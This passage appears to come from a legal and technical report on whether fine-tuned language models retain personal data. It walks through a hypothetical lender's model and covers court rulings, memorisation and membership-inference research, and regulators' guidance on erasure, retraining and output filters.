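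The experiment is weaker support than the point about formats. It concerns one of the most written-about people alive, whose name and office must appear in the training data a huge number of times. Nolte and colleagues chose a public figure to avoid exposing anyone else, and say their argument applies to any personal data. Legally it may, but researchers have to measure whether a model retains information about a customer whose file it processed three times.

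They also draw on *Algorithms that remember* (2018), in which Veale, Binns and Edwards proposed that some models could meet the legal definition of personal data because attacks can recover their training data. The paper likened such models to pseudonymised data, which someone can connect to a person only with additional information, such as a list matching codes to names. The GDPR generally treats pseudonymised data as personal.

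In practice, Nolte and colleagues are closer to the EDPB than their criticism of regulators suggests. They too ask whether someone could extract data in a way that makes identifying a person "reasonably likely", and they accept that a model could count as anonymous under that test, though they expect few to. They mainly object to the idea that the law can't apply to weights because erasing data from them would be unmanageable. They argue that difficulty in complying is a reason to develop better methods or adapt what the law requires, and has no bearing on whether the data is there. That seems right, and it fits the GDPR, which has no general exception for technical difficulty.

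California's AB 1008, which took effect in January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act so that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed and encrypted files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". A Californian company therefore can't rely on the argument that a model holds no personal information because it contains only numbers.

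AB 1008 doesn't specify how much effort it can take to extract personal information from a system that counts as "capable" of outputting it. A system that discloses a customer's address in reply to an ordinary question clearly qualifies, but one that does so only after a million carefully designed prompts is harder to classify. Because the law refers to systems, a company might also argue that a filter blocking all personal information takes its system outside the definition, even if the weights contain such information. The amendment changes only a definition, so the right to deletion still covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, and the Act still exempts information covered by federal financial privacy law. A California lender might therefore have no duties under the Act for most of its account files, while a retailer that trained a model on customer emails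 would not have this exemption.

### Someone who has only the weights

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether data can be personal for one organisation but not for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Spain's Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which could not access the list matching codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

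The court held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. But the SRB could identify them, and its duty to inform them arose when it collected the comments, so whether Deloitte could identify them was irrelevant to that duty.

The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) had already suggested a similar approach to language models. It treated the prompt as the means of identification, so the test for each application is whether someone is reasonably likely to use a prompt that would identify a person. A model could then hold personal data for a bank whose staff ask it about customers by name, but not for a company that uses it only to correct spelling.

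The ruling does little to help the lender, which has the files and knows whose they are. A company that buys the finished model and never sees the files has a better argument, but only if it would need additional information to identify anyone. Deloitte saw codes instead of names, whereas the lender left the names in. One reply from the model could therefore contain both a customer's name and the default, and the buyer could identify the customer without a separate list. If the lender had replaced names with codes before training, the buyer's position would be much more like Deloitte's.

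If the files are coded, the ruling could also change the lender's own position when the retention period ends. While the lender keeps the list that matches codes to customers, it can identify anyone whose details it gets out of the model. After it destroys the 2020 files and their part of the list, it may have no reasonable way to do so. The weights, though unaltered, might then stop being personal data about those customers. No court has held this about a model, and the argument would fail for a history so distinctive that an employee recognised it. It would also fail if the lender gave the model to a credit bureau that could identify the customers, because the court accepted that data can count as personal for the organisation that passes it on when the recipient has the means to identify people.

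### What the copyright courts found

Judges in copyright cases have had to decide whether a model contains works from its training data, a factual question close to the one in the privacy dispute. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On November 11, 2025, a Munich regional court ruled that the lyrics memorised in the model were themselves reproductions, as were the lyrics in its replies, according to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*.

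In GEMA v OpenAI, simple requests for the words or chorus of a song were enough to retrieve them. The Munich Regional Court ruled out coincidence because the texts were long and complex, and rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify specific data in the model, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were often close to 100%. The judges found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025) and considered it unnecessary to settle how memorisation works in detail.

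This undercuts two of the Hamburg commissioner's arguments. Coincidence can't plausibly explain a long enough passage, and a court can find that a model contains something without knowing where. The judgment was not final when IRIS Merlin, a European legal newsletter, covered it and called an appeal by OpenAI very likely. According to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026), the same court ruled for GEMA again on July 31, 2026, this time against the AI music company Suno, which must pay damages. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the court again found memorisation in the model and compared this to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still hold the picture or song.

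A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached a different conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. The photo agency Getty Images argued that the model was an "infringing copy" because making its weights in the UK would have infringed copyright (Adde, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2026). Justice Joanna Smith disagreed, writing that training changes the weights but the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

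The Munich and London courts had different evidence before them, although The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents their rulings as direct opposites, and on the law they may be. The Munich judges had lyrics that the model had reproduced. In London, Getty's argument depended on how Stability had made the model, not on anyone having recovered Getty's photographs from the weights. The London ruling is therefore weak evidence about a model that does reproduce its training records.

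Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" (High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Because the appeal is about how to read a statute, Getty could win without the judges finding that the weights contain any photographs.

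The EU's Court of Justice may not resolve the disagreement soon. Its first generative AI case, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, was brought by a Hungarian publisher. Advocate General Szpunar (2026), who advises the court, recommended in November that it decline to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. Szpunar discussed those questions anyway, but warned that some of the views were provisional.

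Copyright reasoning applies only partly to personal data. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is "straightforward" to extract. This test resembles the GDPR's question about reasonable means, but the EDPB's standard is much stricter. A work could be too hard to extract for the model to contain a copy of it, even if the chance of extracting a person's data from the same model is more than insignificant.

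Copyright and data protection law also protect different things. Copyright protects the expression in a work, so a model that kept only the fact that a named customer defaulted in 2022 would probably not infringe copyright. That fact is still personal data, even if the model words it differently each time or gets the year wrong. The laws also treat the location of the weights differently. If Getty won, Stability might still avoid liability for the web version of its model because those weights sit on servers outside the UK, as Taylor Wessing (2026) points out, but a lender established in the EU can't avoid the GDPR by moving its weights abroad.

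### Narrow and general models

Critics of the Munich ruling argue that models are far too small to contain their training data. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the ruling, cites an estimate that a language model can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. That is about 450 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters, while training sets are hundreds of gigabytes or more. The post also argues that a model that can reproduce a work doesn't necessarily store it.

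Fine-tuning data, by contrast, can be small enough to fit within a model's estimated capacity. If each of the lender's 120,000 files held 2,000 characters, together they would come to about 240 megabytes, which is less than that capacity, although information already stored in the base model would take up much of it. If the same estimate applies to adapters, one with 10 million weights could hold about 4.5 megabytes, enough for some 2,250 files word for word. These figures are upper limits, and how much a model actually retains would have to be tested by experiment. But the lender can't use size alone to show that its model holds nobody's data.

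Most of the EDPB's factors also make a narrow model harder to defend as anonymous. The training set is small, and each record is precise and describes one person. The lender knows who is in it, and its employees can recognise a customer from details that would mean nothing to a stranger. They can also check an output against the customer files until those expire. The developer of a general model often can't say whether a particular private individual appears in its training data, though the model may be able to output a lot of information about public figures. The main factor in the lender's favour is that it can restrict access to a few employees. A model that answers customers' emails is more exposed, even if customers never see the weights.

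Fine-tuning makes it easier to identify which weights are in question. If the lender used an adapter and kept it separate, any personal data in the base model came from the original developer's training. The lender's expired files could have left a trace only in the adapter, so the lender has to show that the chance of recovering data about any of the 20,000 customers from 2020 from the adapter is insignificant. If a test recovers even one of their payment histories with a name attached, the lender still holds a record it was supposed to have destroyed.

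## How much of its training records a fine-tuned model keeps

Researchers cannot read a record such as a payment history directly from a model's weights, so they infer what the model has memorised by prompting it or examining the probabilities it gives to particular pieces of text. How much they find depends heavily on the test, and the same adapter can look safe in one test but appear to leak records in another.

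### Extraction

In an extraction test, the tester gives the model a prefix, the text that comes just before a piece of information in a training record, and checks whether the model continues with the right information. Doing this for many records gives a match rate. The tester usually makes the model output its most probable token at each step so the result is repeatable. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues drew attention to the risk in 2021, when they got OpenAI's GPT-2 to reproduce passages of its training data word for word.

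In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tried to extract people's names from models fine-tuned on records somewhat like the lender's. They trained Llama 3.2 1B, an open model from Meta with about a billion weights, for 10 to 25 passes over the data with a memory-saving form of LoRA. One dataset held about 30,000 synthetic financial texts, and another held 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. The names appeared only in the inputs, and the model didn't need them for its task.

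Given the 50 tokens before each name, the model fine-tuned on the financial texts supplied the right name 3,601 times. The original model did so 3,402 times without any fine-tuning, so the high count alone doesn't show a serious leak. On the hospital records, each model got one name right. When the researchers added the first letter of the name to the prefix, the original model got 25 right and the fine-tuned one 91, though each total covered only 15 different names. Over several training runs, the fine-tuned model averaged about 46 correct answers.

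A model can also complete a detail correctly because the prompt already contains most of it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 32 languages, using general models rather than fine-tuned ones. The largest model correctly completed 527 email addresses, about 1% of those tried. By the paper's measure of overlapping text, the prompt already contained about 90% of the address when the model succeeded and 50% when it failed. Some of the phone numbers it got right followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When there was little overlap, recovery fell almost to zero. So if the lender's model completes an email address from a prompt that includes the customer's name, the lender has learned very little about what is in the weights.

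A failed extraction is also weak evidence that the model hasn't kept a record, because another prompt might have worked. Szep and colleagues treat their match rates as roughly a lower bound.

### Exposure of planted strings

Developers can control for guessing by planting invented strings, known as canaries, in the training data. After training, they rank the planted string against other strings that could have been in its place, according to how probable the model finds each one. Carlini and colleagues introduced the resulting score, called exposure, in 2019. In the form given by Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, it is

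$$\text{exposure}=\log_2(\text{number of candidates})-\log_2(\text{rank of the true string})$$

Suppose the lender adds a fictitious customer whose reference code is one of 1,024 possible codes. If the model ranks the true code first, the exposure is 10 − 0 = 10 bits, the maximum. If it ranks the code fourth, the exposure is 10 − 2 = 8 bits, and at rank 512 it is 1 bit. A model that had never seen the code would rank it at random and score about 1.4 bits on average, so only a score well above that is evidence that the model memorized the code.

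The result of a memorization test also depends on which alternatives a planted record is ranked against. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) planted 20 invented network identifiers, ten times each, among 3,000 real records, then ranked each identifier against 100 alternatives in the same format. If the alternatives had been in other formats, a model that had learned only what such identifiers look like would have scored well.

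Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how many bits of a planted string an adapter had stored, using the string's probability instead of its rank. They trained the adapter on a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with three passes over 2,000 examples based on synthetic personnel records. They planted eight-digit numbers among these examples, each number holding 26.4 bits of information. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared in one example, 18.9 bits if it appeared in four and 23.8 bits if it appeared in sixteen.

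There are 90 million possible eight-digit numbers. Storing 4.5 bits about one of them is roughly equivalent to narrowing the possibilities to 4 million, still far too many to extract the right one. Storing 18.9 bits leaves about 180 possibilities, and 23.8 bits leaves about six. A model can therefore retain measurable information about a record without being able to reproduce it. These figures are averages, and an adapter may store some numbers much better than others.

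### Membership inference

A membership inference test estimates whether a particular record was in the training set. Reza Shokri and colleagues developed the method in 2017 by training imitation models and comparing their outputs on records that were and weren't in their training data. The tester needs the text of the record, so the lender would mainly use the test to audit its own model. A positive result shows that the customer's file left a detectable trace, and it could confirm to an outsider who had the text that the person was the lender's customer, but it doesn't recover the customer's default from the model.

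Researchers often report an average score called the AUC, the chance that the test rates a random training record above a random record from outside the set. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC can be close to 0.5 even when the test identifies some people with certainty. For example, a test that did so for 120 of the lender's 120,000 customers and guessed for everyone else would have an AUC of 0.5005.

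Carlini and colleagues argued in 2022 that testers should instead fix a low false positive rate, such as wrongly flagging 1% of records that were never used in training, and report the true positive rate, the share of training records the test catches at that setting. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports that a simple test scored the same AUC, 0.742, on two versions of GPT-2, each fine-tuned on a different set of news articles. At a 1% false positive rate, however, it caught 2.0% of the training records in one and 5.5% in the other.

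Their own test focuses on the tokens the fine-tuned model gets wrong. Training on a record raises the probability of the right token even where the model still prefers another. The test adds up these increases relative to the original model and divides the sum by the sum of the decreases. The table compares its results for full fine-tuning and LoRA adapters on news articles after three training passes.

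| Model | Full fine-tuning, 1% false positives | Adapter, 1% | Full fine-tuning, 0.1% | Adapter, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% | 98.1% | 4.3% |

If the rate for the Llama-2 adapter held for the lender's model, the test would identify about 3,500 of the 20,000 customers from 2020 at a 1% false positive rate. With full fine-tuning, it would identify nearly all of them.

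### How far adapters help

A stronger test removes much of the large safety advantage that adapters appear to have in the table. Marek and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Pythia 1B, an open model, on a set of chat dialogues. A test that compared the result with the original model had an AUC of 0.51, close to chance. When they instead compared it with a second model, fine-tuned in the same way on a different part of the same dataset, the AUC rose to 0.86. On five other datasets, this second test had an AUC of 1.00, the same as for full fine-tuning. An outsider would struggle to get suitable data for the comparison model, but the lender could train one on part of its own files.

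Results from extraction studies also conflict on adapters. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on scientific papers for ten passes and had each model write 1,000 passages from an almost empty prompt. They checked the output with plagiarism-detection software. When each training sample appeared 20 times, the rate of paraphrased copying passed 50% with full fine-tuning and stayed near zero with LoRA. Yet the adapter Tan and colleagues trained stored most of a number that appeared in only four examples.

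The most likely explanation is that Wang and Li let the model write about anything, whereas Tan and colleagues asked it the exact question that the planted number answered. The second situation is more realistic for the lender, whose employees know customers' names and might well ask about one of them.

Adapters can store only a limited amount of data. Tan and colleagues trained them on random tokens until they could store little more, and found a capacity of 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 when they retrained the whole model. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million weights could hold about 2.5 to 4.3 megabytes, a little less than the estimate for whole models implied. Ordinary text compresses well, but the lender's 240 megabytes of files would fit only if compressed more than fiftyfold.

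### What makes a record more likely to stay

Extra training passes increase retention, but records can be detected after just one. In a smaller experiment with full fine-tuning of GPT-2-XL, Ilić and colleagues identified 54.1% of training records after one pass and 90.2% after three, at a 1% false positive rate.

Repetition within the training set also strongly affects the extraction of planted numbers, but it is a poor predictor of which real names can be extracted. In the hospital records, the number of times a name appeared explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often Szep and colleagues extracted it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the size of the training steps about tenfold. They suspect that the surrounding text and whether the name helps with the task matter more than repetition.

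The evidence on model size is mixed. In Wang and Li's experiments, larger models copied more with full fine-tuning but not with adapters. In the table above, however, detection rises with model size for adapters. Szep and colleagues found that larger models produced more correct names even before fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning models of 8 to 12 billion weights didn't consistently increase the number. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about the largest models that companies rent through the cloud.

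Rare strings are a long-standing concern because a model can't work them out from general patterns and has to store them. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) reports that, with full fine-tuning, Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, memorised completely random planted strings after ten repetitions. Small adapters memorised text more easily when it was close to what the original model might have written. Larger adapters could memorise more unusual strings and needed fewer repetitions. A small adapter might therefore protect an account number better than an ordinary sentence about a missed payment.

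How much a model keeps also depends on the training method. Tan and colleagues also trained an adapter by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. The adapter stored none of the planted numbers, because the model almost never guessed one and so was never rewarded for it. The lender can't rely on this result, because it trains its model to copy replies its staff wrote.

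### Removing one person's data can expose another's

A record's risk also depends on the other records in the training set. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, inserted real email addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia articles, each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on the modified articles. They gave the model 25,000 short prompts taken from web pages and collected every address from the training data that it produced. They then deleted those addresses, fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-2-XL on the remaining data and repeated the prompts.

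The retrained model no longer revealed the deleted addresses, but it did reveal other people's addresses that the first model had not. The same prompts kept producing addresses until the fourth round of deletion and retraining. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check whether randomness in training explained this, the researchers retrained five models without deleting anything. These revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a deletion.

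The first model had already given fairly high probabilities to the newly exposed addresses. They seem to have been almost extractable, and deleting the other addresses made them extractable. Borkar and colleagues link this to the "onion effect", which earlier research found in image classifiers, where removing one layer of memorised examples exposes another.

Adding data can have a similar effect. When the researchers trained a model on the full set of addresses instead of a tenth of it, they extracted over seven times as many addresses from that tenth. In 177 cases, a model didn't output an address soon after training on it, but did after further training on similar text. When the researchers removed the text that overlapped with the names in those addresses and repeated the later training, all but 10 of the addresses stopped appearing.

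So if the lender retrains without the 2020 files, it can't assume that its earlier test results still hold for the other 100,000 customers. And if it builds its 2027 model on top of the 2026 one, new files about people with similar names could cause the new model to output old details that no test had recovered.

### Finding one customer in the model

An employee types in the name of a customer whose file records a default that never happened, and the model replies that the customer defaulted in March 2022 on a debt of €1,840. That answer may have come from the weights, but the software might also have put the account details into the prompt or fetched them from a retrieval index. The model could also have inferred a default from the wording of the employee's question, or made one up. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that a model may also fail to memorise a record it trained on, so finding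 the customer in the training file doesn't establish whether the model kept the record.

The lender can rule out some of these explanations by disconnecting the index, leaving the account details out of the prompt and asking the original model the same question. It should also test details that are hard to guess. The exact month and amount of a default are much better evidence than whether the customer defaulted, because if a third of the customers in the training files had defaulted, a model that answered "yes" about everyone would be right a third of the time.

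*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces a test of whether a model has learned a fact about a named person. The test puts the true fact and each of a set of false alternatives into the same sentence in turn, using several wordings, and ranks them by probability. To correct for facts that are common, it measures how much more probable each version becomes when the sentence contains the person's name instead of "this person". It then subtracts part of the increase that similar names produce. If the true fact still ranks first, it counts as learned. Across 200 people and 15 models, larger models had memorised more, and models had memorised more about people with a larger web presence.

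Those results don't apply to most of the lender's customers, because they have little web presence, but the method could still work for them. The method needs the probabilities of individual tokens. Hosted services often reveal these only in part, though Staufer notes that testers can sometimes reconstruct them through repeated queries.

The results from Tan and colleagues give a rough idea of what the lender might find. Suppose the default could have fallen in any of 72 months and been for any whole number of euros up to 10,000, which makes 720,000 combinations, or about 19.5 bits. If the file appeared once in the training set and the adapter kept the same share of its information as it kept of the planted numbers, the adapter would hold about 3.3 bits. The model would then be ten times as likely as a random guess to produce the recorded month and amount, but would still do so only about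 once in 72,000 attempts. If the same details appeared in four training examples, the chance would be about one in 45.

The lender's own figure could be lower, because its training examples include the account details in the prompt and the model can learn to copy them instead of storing them. It could also be higher with a larger adapter or more training passes. Either way, the lender has no basis for telling the customer that the model holds nothing from the file, though the customer can't assume it holds the whole file, because the adapter has room for at most a fraction of the training set.

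To test for one customer at a time, the tester has to know what to look for. For this customer, that is the false default, since the model trained on the wrong entry. Once the lender overwrites that entry with the correction, it no longer has the detail it needs for the test. It also loses the details it needs to test for the 2020 files when it destroys them. Article 11 of the GDPR doesn't oblige a controller to keep extra information just to identify someone, and Grasshoff and colleagues doubt how far the law can require such audits, which may intrude on other people's privacy. The CNIL accepts that a controller may be unable to find a person in its model. The lender is in a better position than most controllers, but only if it runs the tests while it still lawfully holds the files.

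## What regulators ask of the model when a record must go

The GDPR does not explain how to erase data from a model's weights. European authorities have begun to publish guidance on this, but most of it is written for individual deletion requests, and most of the lender's files will expire without one.

### The French guidance, step by step

The most detailed guidance is the CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (5 January 2026). It says people can exercise their rights over the training data as they would over any large dataset. They can also exercise them over the model, unless it counts as anonymous under the EDPB's test. The CNIL wants a controller to tell the person making a request whether it took the request to be about the data or the model, especially if it has changed the data but the model still reflects the old version.

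When someone makes a request about a model, the controller first tries to find that person in the model. If the controller can show that it is unable to identify them, it may tell them so. The person can then supply more information, such as a username, a photograph or the prompts that made the model reveal their details. The controller need not keep training data just to identify people later, but if it still has the data, it can search there for the person before testing whether the model has stored what the search found. For generative models, the CNIL recommends an internal procedure for querying the model with a list of carefully chosen prompts.

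If these tests neither confirm nor rule out that the model memorised someone's data, the CNIL recommends that the controller tell the person memorisation is possible. If the training data still exists and includes the person, the controller should confirm that it used their data for training.

The controller then has to decide what response would be proportionate. The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data, and the harm if the model disclosed it, against the controller's freedom to run its business. The burden on the business depends on whether a remedy is feasible, how much computing, money and staff time it would take, and its environmental impact. False statements can count heavily in the person's favor, for example if a model wrongly accuses someone of a crime or describes them as dead.

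The CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy because it removes or corrects the data in the model itself. The controller changes the training data and retrains the model on it. It can retrain periodically to handle several requests at once, but it must still answer each person within the usual one to three months. The time needed for retraining can justify taking up to three months, provided the controller tells the person. If the next retraining falls after the deadline, the controller can filter the model's outputs in the meantime.

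Retraining also leaves old versions in circulation. The CNIL expects the controller to supply the retrained model to its users, to require them by contract to use an up-to-date version if necessary, and to encourage them to delete earlier ones. The lender would have to check its saved checkpoints and any copies in other regions.

Where retraining is disproportionate, whether temporarily or permanently, the CNIL accepts filters if the controller shows that they work and can't be bypassed. It prefers a general rule that detects and masks personal data to a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights. A blacklist can expose the people on it, because someone who notices that the model answers differently when a particular name comes up may work out that this person objected.

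The CNIL warns that if unlearning techniques improve, controllers may have to grant requests they can refuse today. It would prefer controllers to avoid the problem by anonymising the training data or, failing that, making sure that the trained model is anonymous.

### A public figure and an insurance claimant

The CNIL illustrates the balance with two examples. In one, a large language model trained on many public sources gives users accurate information about the roles of certain public figures. One of these figures asks the developer to erase their data from the model. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse.

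The other example is a model trained on real cases to help insurance companies. The developer did not make it anonymous because that would have undermined its performance, so it can still reveal personal data. A claimant who had not objected to the training finds that some questions make the model disclose information about the financial settlement of their claim. The claimant requests erasure, and the developer "must then in principle propose solutions".

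The lender's model is much closer to the insurance model. It does a narrow job, and its training data is private financial records about people with no public role. The public has little interest in learning from a chatbot that a particular customer missed a payment in 2022.

But the examples differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most. The CNIL mentions the cost of retraining only for the public figure, so it's unclear whether the insurance developer could refuse if retraining were just as expensive. "Solutions" also need not mean retraining, since a robust filter might be enough if retraining were disproportionate. The lender would struggle to argue that retraining is disproportionate, because its fine-tuning run of 1,500 steps is tiny compared with training a large language model from scratch. It would have a better case if the service hosting its model had stopped accepting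 training jobs, although having chosen that service could weaken that argument.

The insurance claimant had also seen the model's output. The CNIL gives no example of a private individual whose details may be in a model but have never appeared in its output, and most of the lender's customers are in that position.

### Is there a right to retraining?

In a 2023 paper on machine unlearning and the right to erasure, Juliussen and colleagues concluded that Article 17 includes a right to retraining. Article 17 has no general exception for technical difficulty, which gives their conclusion some support. If the weights hold a customer's data and only retraining will remove it, the duty to erase seems to require retraining.

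The CNIL doesn't accept a general right of this kind, writing that the right to erasure "essentially results from the right to object". Under Article 21, a controller can reject an objection if it has compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests, which gives the CNIL a legal basis for weighing the cost of retraining against the request. This reasoning fits the public figure's case, since developers of general models usually rely on their legitimate interests, and people can object to processing on that basis.

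The CNIL's argument from the right to object makes less sense for the other grounds of erasure, such as the end of the purpose or withdrawn consent, because none of them lets the controller keep the data for compelling reasons. It doesn't help the lender, which must erase its 2020 files because it no longer needs them. The lender can only make the weaker argument that proportionality is a general principle of EU law.

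Companies take a different approach, according to Kota's *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, an analysis for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). When someone asks for erasure, they delete the source data everywhere they store it and exclude the person from future training runs, fine-tuning jobs and feedback loops, but they don't retrain models that have already learned from the data. Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, defends this as the most honest approach available, because a company can guarantee and audit an exclusion, whereas unlearning is not yet reliable enough to prove compliance. Kota acknowledges that no enforcement case has tested this position.

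The defence applies only if the training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and tests already show that the model isn't memorising or leaking data. Kota argues that retraining would then do little for that person's privacy, because billions of parameters dilute the influence of their data. If any condition fails, Kota accepts that a planned refresh of the model is "back on the table".

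The dilution argument is weaker for a small adapter trained on a narrow set of files. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, an adapter stored a measurable part of a number that appeared in only one training example. Lenders and hospitals also can't assume that their models meet the leakage condition, since the result depends heavily on which test they run.

The CNIL's and Kota's approaches are fairly similar in practice, because a company that excludes someone's data from its next model, and then replaces the current model with the new one, has retrained without that data. They differ mainly in the deadline. Under the CNIL's approach, the company has up to three months to respond, and needs a filter if the new model will take longer. Kota's approach sets no date for the replacement, so the old model could remain in use for years after the company has told the customer that it deleted their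 data.

### What other authorities have said

The EDPB's most recent guidance on generative AI, the draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), acknowledges the difficulty but doesn't cover the lender. The guidelines concern personal data that private companies collect from the internet to train models, including by fine-tuning. They exclude an organisation's own data but note that data protection law still applies to it. The EDPB adopted the draft on 7 July and took comments until 30 October.

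The draft states that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" with current technology. It lists this among the consequences for people that a company must weigh when it relies on legitimate interests. The difficulty of deletion can therefore count against training on the data at all. It can also help a company that later wants to avoid retraining.

The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) most specific advice on trained models is about special category data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions or sexual orientation, which the GDPR generally bans companies from processing. Any large web scrape is likely to include some. The EDPB draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that this ban applies to search engines within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The same reasoning might help a developer that collected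 such data only incidentally, if it took steps to keep the data from spreading. If sensitive data still appeared in the model's output, the developer would have to block it immediately, for example with a stronger filter, and consider unlearning in the longer term. The EDPB suggests that an unlearning method that guaranteed deletion might one day replace both filters and retraining.

Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), a critique on a law firm's blog, objects to the comparison with search engines. A search engine can remove a result for one person and show that it has done so, but a model's developer can only hide what the model has learned. The critique also argues that filters shouldn't help a company pass the legitimate interests test, because the data stays in the weights and the interference with people's rights is just as great.

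That second argument is overstated, because a working filter makes disclosure less likely, and disclosure is much of the harm. It is stronger against using a filter to meet a duty to erase, which depends on whether the company still has the data. The search-engine comparison also suits a fine-tuned model better than a general one. The lender can delete its adapter and train another without the customer's file, while the developer of a general model could retrain without the file only at enormous cost.

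In one of the EDPB's examples, a company fine-tunes a model on discussions scraped from a closed group of 5,000 people, including their full names and email addresses. Because the company can contact them, it must inform each of them about the scraping. The example doesn't cover erasure, but the lender, like this company, knows exactly whose records it used and would find it hard to claim that its training data was too large or obscure to trace.

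The EDPB's 2025 coordinated action on erasure examined how controllers delete records in general. According to a summary by the accountancy firm Forvis Mazars, it found poorly justified retention periods, missing automatic deletion and "anonymisation" that was often reversible. The last finding is a warning for any company that plans to call its model anonymous, but the findings don't settle what such a company must do to the weights. The CNIL refers controllers interested in unlearning to *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision* (2025), an expert report published by the EDPB that reviews techniques for correcting and erasing data in AI systems.

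Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there. It engaged with companies on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, according to *Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (2026). The report itself, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026), has chapters on the right to object, data minimisation and the legal basis for training, but none on erasure. The DPC focuses on changing products before launch, when there may be no trained model to correct.

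The DPC (2026) took the same preventive approach in a statement on 4 December. Several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read, and the DPC had secured their commitments not to. It called such training a serious intrusion that breaches the GDPR, and reminded people that they can opt out of AI training. The statement doesn't address what a company should do if it has already trained a model on such messages. It concerns agents with access to people's private accounts, so it doesn't directly cover a lender using emails that customers sent to the lender.

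German authorities have been stricter about filters. In its 2024 guidance on AI, the conference of federal and state data protection authorities (DSK) took the view that blocking an output is not erasure under Article 17, because the data may still be available in the model. It accepted that filters can help protect people. In June 2025, in guidance on technical measures for AI systems, the DSK asked developers to plan from the design stage how they will act on people's rights. The Hamburg commissioner belongs to the DSK, but on that office's view of weights, the model would contain nothing to erase.

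The UK ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* reports that the developers and industry bodies that responded mostly considered retraining impractical or technically unfeasible. They wanted companies to handle erasure and correction in the application around the model, particularly with output filters. One large developer argued that the companies deploying a model should be mainly responsible for people's rights. That would make little difference to the lender, which both trains and deploys its model.

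The ICO's guidance on AI and data protection, revised in 2023, distinguishes between models that contain training records by design and those that leak them by accident. The first group includes some older types of model that store a few training examples. For these, the ICO accepts that erasure may require retraining or deleting the model, and expects the cost to be manageable for an organisation with well-organised systems. For models that leak data by accident, the ICO accepts that people's rights may be difficult or impossible to exercise. Fine-tuned language models usually fall into this second group. The ICO wants organisations to keep checking whether anyone could infer personal data from such a model, but does not require them to retrain it.

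### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, includes a draft rule on special category data left in models. If removing the data took disproportionate effort, the rule would let a developer keep it out of outputs and away from third parties instead.

EU governments kept this structure in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick, the exemption would cover only sensitive data that remained in the training data incidentally, not data the developer collected on purpose. The website says developers could use the alternative to deletion where deletion is technically impossible. That threshold would be stricter than the Commission's if the final law used it, because retraining can be possible but very expensive.

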